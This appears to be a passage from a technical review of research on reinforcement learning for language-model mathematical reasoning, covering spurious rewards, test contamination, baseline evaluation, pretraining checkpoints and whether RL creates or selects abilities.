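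Wu and colleagues take this as proof that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. It is good evidence that strength alone is not enough to produce them. But long calculations also differ from competition problems in ways unrelated to memory. If random rewards strengthen a habit such as writing code, they will help only on problems where that habit is useful, and writing code without running it is of limited use for calculating an answer correctly to six decimal places. New competition problems make a fairer comparison. The small gains on AIME 2025 favor contamination, but the exam is too short for them to be strong evidence.

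Memory alone does not easily explain the large gain on MinervaMath. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the test's questions, which suggests little contamination, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that MinervaMath was one of the two tests with the largest changes after training with spurious rewards. A model might still remember an answer without remembering the wording of its question.

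The contamination and clipping explanations can also both be true. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping explanation and use it to explain how training brings out memorized answers. They argue that on MATH-500 the correct answer already has a high probability and only the required format is unlikely, so the score jumps once the model learns the format. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, so it can move between 0.4 and 0.6 without being clipped, and clipping rarely has any effect.

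### A memory circuit inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for the memorized answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's internal computation by comparing the model before and after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model gave higher probability to the correct answers and lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo2 gave lower probability to both after training. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were new, the correct answers stayed improbable.

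They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and traced the improvement mainly to layers 18 to 20. They think these layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and later layers adjust to the result. Restoring the original weights in part of those three layers lowered accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%.

They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That would also include questions on which the model had only learned to finish its answer properly. Yan and colleagues report that the untrained model already reached 78% on this set, so many of the questions must have been within its reach.

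Their most careful experiment uses a detector on layer 19 to flag prompts likely to trigger recall, and weakens the circuit only for those prompts. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after training, the detector flagged 79. With the circuit weakened, the model got 19 of those 79 wrong again. The detector flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, partly because the researchers set its threshold so that it would rarely flag clean questions.

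About 15% of the gains depended on the circuit in this test. That is a minimum, because the detector could miss cases and the test only partly weakened the circuit. The result is direct evidence that recall contributed to the gains, but much weaker evidence that it produced most of them, since 109 of the 128 gains remained.

### How low was the starting score?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler objection that papers often understate how well the models performed before training. They examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one on single examples, and compared the reported scores of the untrained models with Alibaba's own figures and with standardized evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported scores were well below these. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's reported score was lower than the score the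 untrained model got when someone else tested it. In those cases, better prompts, settings and methods of extracting answers could have achieved as much as the training.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Shao and colleagues' own tests. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts before reinforcement learning, including a paragraph of lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin used as filler text.

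| Prompt | MATH-500 | Answers with a readable final result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The filler text raised the model's score, with no reinforcement learning, to within two points of its score after training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues note that randomly picked text doesn't always help, but the experiment shows that this model's score can easily change by 20 points without the model learning anything.

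Formatting problems explain part of the low starting score. With the default prompt, about a fifth of the answers had no readable result and counted as wrong. If those answers had been as accurate as the others, the score would have been about 63%, almost exactly the score reached with the format reward. Formatting problems can't explain the improvement from the filler text, which made only slightly more answers readable but made the readable ones far more accurate.

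Wu and colleagues found a related problem with the chat template, the markers that set off a user's message. Base models haven't learned to expect these markers, and adding them sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen base models. The base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given no template and set to always choose the most likely token, scored about as high as it did after reinforcement learning.

A LessWrong reader of Chandak and colleagues' critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM ...*, pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gains from training unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models in the same way would be ideal.

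Shao and colleagues' other runs partly fill this gap. They trained the model with several prompts, and three that started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% ended with similar scores. A better prompt therefore shrinks the gain, here by up to 14 points. If training with random rewards also reaches the same final score from each prompt, its gain would fall from 21.4 points to about 8, and the gain from true answers from 29.1 to about 15.

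However, a low starting score isn't enough to produce a gain. OLMo2-7B started at only 9.0%, which left it plenty of room to improve by learning the format, but random rewards didn't improve its score.

### A strong base or a familiar test

Most of these findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues' gains on Llama don't contradict Shao and colleagues' failures, because Chen's group used a Llama model trained on R1's solutions and Shao's used ordinary versions. Clipping may explain how an uninformative reward can push a model toward likely answers, contamination is one reason those answers might be correct, and a poor prompt is one reason the model wasn't already giving them. The remaining conflict is over clipping, because two groups ran nearly the same experiment on the same model and got opposite results. They used different prompts and possibly different training software, and results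 vary so much between runs that neither group did enough runs to settle the question. Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) also regard the mechanism as unsettled.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a strong base model for mathematics. On Wu and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic problems, it learned to beat the best of its own 16 earlier answers, but only when trained with a correct reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not learn to do this. Qwen's improvement under random rewards is a poor measure of its mathematical strength because that improvement depended on the prompt, the model's habit of writing code, and test questions it could partly recite.

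An uninformative reward is harmless only when the behavior it strengthens happens to be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a faulty checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Rewarding the same word had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends that researchers use random or other spurious rewards as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, subtracting the control's gain from the 29.1-point gain with true answers leaves 7.7 points attributable to the true answers. This estimate is crude because true answers also moved the model away from code later in training and may have improved it in a different way. For OLMo2-7B, the same subtraction leaves nearly the entire gain.

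Few earlier studies had such a control, and many relied on the same models and tests. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Morris and colleagues, for example, found that training 392 parameters brings most of the benefit of full training, but they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and included MATH-500 in their average. Filler text could probably produce some of that benefit too.

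## When during pretraining simple methods begin to work

Any difference between model families such as Qwen and Llama has many possible causes. Comparing checkpoints of a single model is a cleaner test because the architecture and number of parameters stay fixed during training. If reinforcement learning fails on an early checkpoint and works on a later one, the difference can't be due to model size.

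Checkpoints still differ in more than the amount of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so an early checkpoint isn't quite the same as a finished model trained on that much text. The data mix also changes when mid-training begins, and a later checkpoint has had more chances to see test questions.

### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026), Bansal, Mohri, Qin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. The blog version explains that they didn't use public checkpoints because those are often trained on trillions of tokens of web text, which makes it hard to know how much mathematics the training data included.

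The study applied three recipes to each checkpoint: reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The questions resembled those of GSM8K, and the reward depended mostly on the final answer and slightly on format. Each run continued until its scores stopped improving.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size, five times as many. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model trained this way never saw a worked solution after pretraining.

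That result depends on how good the SFT data is. In the main comparison, SFT used one solution per question. When Bansal and colleagues used all available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-answer accuracy, and SFT alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32.

The early successes were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds improved a lot and others hardly at all. The researchers ran four seeds on the earlier checkpoints and reported the best, so a typical run would score below 18%. In the two runs they show at 4 billion tokens, training rewards were almost identical, but the failed run earned credit only for format on held-out questions. They suspect that such runs learn superficial patterns. These could include memorized answers, since training went through the questions up to ten times. By 10 billion tokens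 the problem had disappeared.

An early checkpoint may not need many more rollouts per question, even though it rarely gets one right. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a finished 1B model, using questions that it answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. Training with groups of 5 rollouts reached similar scores to training with groups of 64 and needed less computation. This may be because GRPO learns from a group only when it contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a question one time in eight, about 49% of groups of 5 meet this condition, as do nearly all groups of 64. The larger group therefore requires about 13 times as many rollouts for about twice the chance of learning something.

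Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Applied after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers think this is because SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover. SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably before reinforcement learning began, and from 10 billion pretraining tokens onward, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32.

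SFT lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step avoided this drop. It also gave the best pass@32 of any recipe that used one solution per question, but its single-answer accuracy was lower.

### More mathematics or more parameters

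Direct reinforcement learning was less successful on the competition problems of MATH. It raised the 1B model's scores by 5 to 10 points but did not match SFT at any checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each of which required training a new model from scratch. The first was a 4B model trained on the same 50 billion tokens, and the second was a 1B model with another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning mixed into its training data.

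The 4B model scored higher than the original 1B model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Adding mathematics data produced a substantially larger gain, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT on MATH. Adding the data also took much less computation, since 10 billion more tokens increase pretraining computation by a fifth, while quadrupling the parameters roughly quadruples it.

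This is strong evidence that data matters more than size, but more than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The experiment therefore compares a general improvement with preparation for a particular test, and the 4B model might do better on tasks it had not been prepared for. Anyone who cares about the final score rather than the gain also has a reason to prefer a larger model.

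### Three responses to training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, followed a larger model over a much longer period. They took 37 public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, 25 from its 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 12 from the 50 billion tokens of mid-training that followed. They trained each checkpoint with correct rewards and, separately, with rewards decided by a coin toss for each answer. The task was arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates, with 800 for training and 200 for testing.

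They call what they measure reachability, which is how far a model can improve under stated limits:

Reach_B(θ₀) = the highest value of E[J(A_B(θ₀))] over all allowed procedures A.

θ₀ is the checkpoint, B the training budget, A_B(θ₀) the model that procedure A produces within that budget, and J its score. The expectation E averages over the randomness of training. Any single procedure gives a lower bound, since a better one may exist.

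Random rewards are useful here because they cannot teach the model which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining two runs with the same coin tosses and sampling but different answer keys. Training never uses the key, so both runs produce the same model. Any improvement must therefore come from the checkpoint and the questions.

The table gives average scores after 500 steps, with the best run in brackets. The averages cover four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

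| Checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% (2.0%) | 1.0% (2.0%) |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% (8.5%) | 3.0% (4.5%) |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% (55.0%) | 3.0% (4.0%) |
| 3,896 billion, end of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% (90.5%) | 6.8% (13.0%) |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 40.3% (77.5%) |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0% | 99.4% (100%) | 7.3% (20.0%) |
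| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 13.8% (23.5%) |

Mao and colleagues divide this development into three regimes. A dormant model improves with neither correct nor random rewards, a receptive one improves only with correct rewards, and an autodidactic (self-taught) one can improve even with random rewards.

The first two regimes are clear in the data. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively. The later checkpoint's average was 26 points higher, and it did better with all four seeds. With only four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so the difference cannot reach statistical significance. Progress after 839 billion tokens was uneven, and none of the four runs at 1,469 billion passed 20%.

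The third regime is much less stable. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards brought an average gain of 26.8 points, but this came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints and was negative at four. Across all twelve, the average gain was 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. Mid-training did change the spread of outcomes. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 finished at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints.

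The timing also depended on the task and the model. At the 462-billion-token checkpoint, correct rewards barely helped with arithmetic but raised the score on questions about invented people and the cities they live in from 3% to about 97%. In programming, correct rewards produced consistent gains only in mid-training. OLMo-3 7B followed roughly the same sequence as OLMo-2. By the end of its mid-training, random rewards raised its average score from 30.0% to 47.7%, which is better evidence for a self-taught stage than OLMo-2 provides.

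### How the scoring affects the regimes

Some of the low starting scores are misleading. A base model often answers the question and then invents another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", OLMo-2's score at the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. So about half of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may have come from the model learning to stop after its answer.

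The same problem could affect the two checkpoints at 3.5%. They might already have differed in arithmetic ability but made the same mistake in presenting their answers. They also match only on single answers, each generated by always taking the most likely token, and may have differed in how often they produced a correct answer when sampled.

Another problem with the later gains from random rewards is that the main scoring rule accepts a correct number without the requested format. When the format was required, all 15 runs that had finished at 50% or higher fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Those models did give more correct numbers, but random rewards did not teach them to follow the instructions.

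### The same answers with different learners

Chen, Li and colleagues had attributed gains under random rewards to how often a model is already right. To test whether this fully explains the gains, Mao and colleagues compared the last checkpoint of pretraining with the first of mid-training, 5 billion tokens later. They had each checkpoint generate a set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same random rewards. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times.

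| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Before | Average after | Median after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% |

The mid-trained checkpoint changed more in both cases, so the difference must depend on something about the model being trained as well as the quality of the answers. The experiment used no clipping, so the gains can't depend on GRPO's clip.

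The best runs make the effect look far larger than it usually was. When the mid-trained checkpoint learned from its own answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, although its best run scored 57%. The 80% came from one run in a group whose median fell below the starting score. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It tested how much the models changed in either direction, using the pretraining checkpoint's answers.

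The comparison looks quite different under the other scoring rule. The pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it learned from, while the mid-trained checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39% in both cases. Random rewards therefore brought the mid-trained checkpoint roughly to where the pretraining checkpoint had started. This fits the idea that random rewards can bring out an existing ability, but it makes the mid-trained model's apparent advantage much harder to interpret.

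To test what the questions contribute, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens and trained the final mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, scores changed by more than 10 points in 16 of 32 runs but improved in only 4 of those. The average score fell from 20.5% to 17.5%, although one run reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, no run changed by more than 10 points. The instruction seems enough to make the model produce mathematical text, which random updates can make better or worse.

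### Picking the best run

The proof that random rewards carry no information about correctness applies to each training run on its own, but not to the best of several runs chosen by accuracy, because that choice uses the answer key.

Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of N runs can introduce at most log₂ N bits of information about the correct answers, or three bits for eight runs. They point out that even one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. In a larger test on the final mid-training checkpoint, 32 runs on ordinary questions averaged 14.0%, below the starting score of 20.5%, but the best reached 78.0%. Selecting the best run, which introduces at most five bits, thus made a procedure that usually did harm appear to add 57 points. This selection resembles Gan and Isola's search among random weight changes.

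Picking the best seed requires the correct answers, so the maxima show only that random updates can reach a good model. Only the averages measure what training without correct answers achieves, and they match the definition of reachability, which uses an expected score. Even the averages involve some selection, because the learning rate was chosen partly by comparing the accuracy of 1,224 earlier runs. Stopping runs at their peak would add more selection, since 35 of the 96 mid-training runs reached 50% at some evaluation and 20 of those had fallen below that by the end.

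Bansal and colleagues reported the best of four seeds for their early checkpoints, which makes those checkpoints look more dependable than they were. This problem is milder because their rewards already depended on correct answers, so selecting the best seed couldn't introduce a kind of information that training had excluded.

### Four billion tokens or 839 billion

The two studies differ widely on when correct rewards first work. Bansal and colleagues first saw them work after 4 billion tokens of pretraining with a 1B model, and Mao and colleagues after 839 billion with a 7B model, about 1,500 times as much pretraining computation. SmolLM2, a 1.7B model that Mao's group also tested, needed even more tokens. Correct rewards left it at 3% or below after almost 10 trillion tokens, but raised it to 54% and 78% in two runs after 10.75 trillion.

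The data mix is probably the main reason. The 1B model was trained on DOLMino, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for OLMo-2's mid-training. Early pretraining in one study is therefore close to mid-training in the other, but without the trillions of tokens of web text before it. DOLMino includes GSM-style problems and GSM8K's own training questions, so the 1B model may well have seen material much like its test from the beginning.

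The concentration of mathematics in the training data may matter more than the total amount. After 4 billion tokens, the 1B model had been trained on about 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics. OLMo-2 would have reached the same amount after 839 billion tokens if only 0.1% of them were mathematics.

The training budgets also differed greatly. Mao and colleagues used one question with four answers per step, or 2,000 answers in a whole run. Bansal and colleagues used 512 questions with 32 answers each, or 16,384 answers in a single step. If each answer had a 2% chance of being correct, about 244 of Bansal's 512 groups would contain a correct answer in one step. At 3.5%, only about 66 of the 500 groups in Mao's entire run would contain one. Some of the checkpoints that Mao and colleagues call dormant might respond to a larger budget, which their definition of reachability allows for.

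The studies also used different tasks and prompts, which makes their results harder to compare. GSM8K's questions are more varied than problems made from templates, which should make them harder, yet the 1B model learned them sooner. Its researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt when they tested a checkpoint before training, while Mao's group gave none and cut answers off at 96 tokens. Examples help a base model answer in the expected form and stop, so the starting scores of 2% in one study and 3.5% in the other don't reflect the same level of ability. Running the larger training recipe on OLMo-2's checkpoint at 462 billion tokens would show how much of the gap is due to the budget.

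### Measuring readiness directly

The number of training tokens means different things for different models, so a developer would do better to measure the checkpoint itself. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning tended to have higher pass@k afterward, on both GSM8K and MATH. A developer can therefore use pass@k to predict the final score with little compute. It is less useful for predicting the gain, since the 4B model started higher on MATH but didn't gain more.

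Pass@k with a large k can help to choose between models that perform similarly on single answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using it to choose which fine-tuned model to train further, without running any reinforcement learning first. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found it the better predictor among checkpoints with similar pass@1. It did not rank all checkpoints correctly, because the order among much earlier ones could depend on the task and the training budget.

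Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, could predict the results from the pretraining loss. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on puzzles. Over the range they studied, the score R grew with the compute C spent on reinforcement learning as

R(C) = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

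where R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds B to the score. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and B itself rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1B language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same tendency. This looks like gradual improvement rather than a point at which a base becomes ready, although SFT came first in these experiments and may have smoothed over the early failures.

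The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed gradually. With a small total budget, a 20-million-parameter chess model did best when only 5% went to reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share rose to 32% because further pretraining helped less and less.

More pretraining can also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. In experiments on synthetic arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains when pretraining had included some moderately hard problems but not many, with pass@128 on much harder problems rising by more than 22 points. The gains were modest when pretraining already covered most of the moderately hard problems. The chess models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, so they may not have reached the point where the gains shrink.

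Gains on individual problems are harder to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that models already trained by reinforcement learning are a better guide to which problems a new run will improve on than measurements made on the base model beforehand. Prediction is hard partly because a base model can fail a problem for reasons unrelated to mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gains tended to be larger on problems where the base model more often stopped without giving a final answer (correlation 0.26).

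## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or selects among existing ones

A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning helps predict how well it will do afterward. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. The base model would then limit what reinforcement learning could achieve, and a developer who wanted to exceed that limit would have to improve the pretraining or distill from a stronger model. If reinforcement learning can instead build new abilities, a weaker base model may only need more of it.

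### The base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. If training creates abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails in any number of attempts. For mathematics, they used models that Zeng and colleagues had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 bases of 7B, 14B and 32B, and two other trained Qwen models. The models generated up to 1,024 answers per problem on six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

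The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. With 128 attempts, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points on the Minerva test. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models there had already gone through some post-training.

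Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that training raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B.

| Attempts per problem | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |

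The base takes the lead at 14 attempts. Anyone who wants a single answer should still prefer the trained model.

Problem B is vulnerable because training rarely produces a correct answer to it. With eight answers per group, 85% of B's groups contain no correct one, while training on problem A keeps changing the weights that both problems share. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies such rarely solved problems as fragile and proposes keeping the model close to its base distribution on them.

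On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of them among the 23. By contrast, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, which shows that this kind of test can detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems.

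| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps, with almost no reduction in the range of problems the model could solve. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. Six reinforcement learning algorithms reached pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on new problems, close to the base model's 69.1%, and all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500. The evidence that this training doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger than the evidence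 that it must narrow it.

The total number of problems solved can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Some of the apparent gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256, even without further training. It is harder to attribute a second result to luck. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

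### Better answers from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling should do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling, so that an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

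Standard low-temperature sampling applies such a power to one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose an answer can begin with word X, which has one continuation, or word Y, which has two. The answer starting with X has probability 0.40, and the two starting with Y have 0.30 each. With a power of four, low-temperature sampling compares 0.40⁴ for X with the combined 0.60⁴ for Y and picks Y 84% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.40⁴ with 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴ and picks X 61% of the time, because X leads to the most likely answer.

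Computing these probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The new version replaces the old one with probability min{1, [p(new)⁴ · q(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ · q(new | old)]}. Here p is the base model's probability for the text, and q is the chance of proposing one version from the other.
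4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

The procedure uses no answer key, checker or training data. The table compares it with GRPO training on the MATH training set.

| Base and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
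| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain with both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A low temperature alone achieved 67% with the first and 54% with the second. With several attempts per problem, power sampling did better than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model. It therefore improved single answers without reducing the range of problems the model could solve.

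This is good evidence for selection, but both base models are Qwen models that had probably memorized part of MATH-500, and power sampling, which favors likely answers, would presumably favor memorized ones too. The third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been post-trained. GRPO lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling scored 73.2%, so the gap between the two methods is better evidence of a failed training run than of the limits of reinforcement learning.

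Power sampling also generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewriting attempts per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. That is 8.84 times as many for the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, and about 130 times as many for a 10,000-token solution with the same settings. Training also takes computation, but the developer does it once instead of on every question. *Scalable Power Sampling* removes the repeated rewriting by adjusting each token's probability for how well the text is likely to continue. It reports results equal to or better than GRPO's, with less than a tenth of the delay of the rewriting method.

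*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal representations. Training changed which outputs the model tended to produce but not how it represented errors in arithmetic.

### What success at large k means

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by guessing. A random guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Guessing alone would therefore solve about 19 of the 30 problems.

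To check whether the base model was just guessing answers, Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that seemed guessable, and the curves still behaved much as before. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The base model evidently solved most of these problems without guessing, though six AIME problems are a very small sample. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

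Chance also affects which problems count as solved. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a second round of sampling could give a different list. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the trained model may have missed some of the four problems it "lost" only by chance.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, so every possible answer has some probability too, and the base model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning could never create an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are a realistic number. That is realistic for a researcher with an answer key, but not for most users. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one-half, the base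 model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding it. Calling that change selection is technically correct but not very informative, so any claim about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has to specify a number of attempts.

### Longer training and controlled pretraining

Mingjie Liu and others argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, who summarize the result in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), say the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed under extensive sampling. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, more training narrowed the model's range, though they left open whether training on a much larger scale could overtake the base model. Problem difficulty may also matter, since Krishnamurthy, Huang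 and Rajaraman, in *Select and Improve* (2026), associate ProRL's result with continued training on challenging data.

Neither side can easily show that a solution is new, because the pretraining data of most models is unknown. Several groups have therefore built their own pretraining data.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Both sides' findings thus appeared with the same base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues saw no expansion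 because they used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining already covers well.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model on a task where they could inspect what it learned. They first pretrained it to rewrite strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right final letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

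It did so by merging steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above. The model first got better at single steps, and merged steps became more common than single ones only after about 12,500 training iterations. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers worked faster at first, then leveled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. This method copies everything in a successful answer, including its mistakes, while GRPO also makes features that are more common in failed answers less likely.

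Even here, the result depended on the base model, because merged steps appeared reliably only if pretraining had included enough runs of consecutive reductions. The same total number of reductions was not enough if fewer of them were consecutive.

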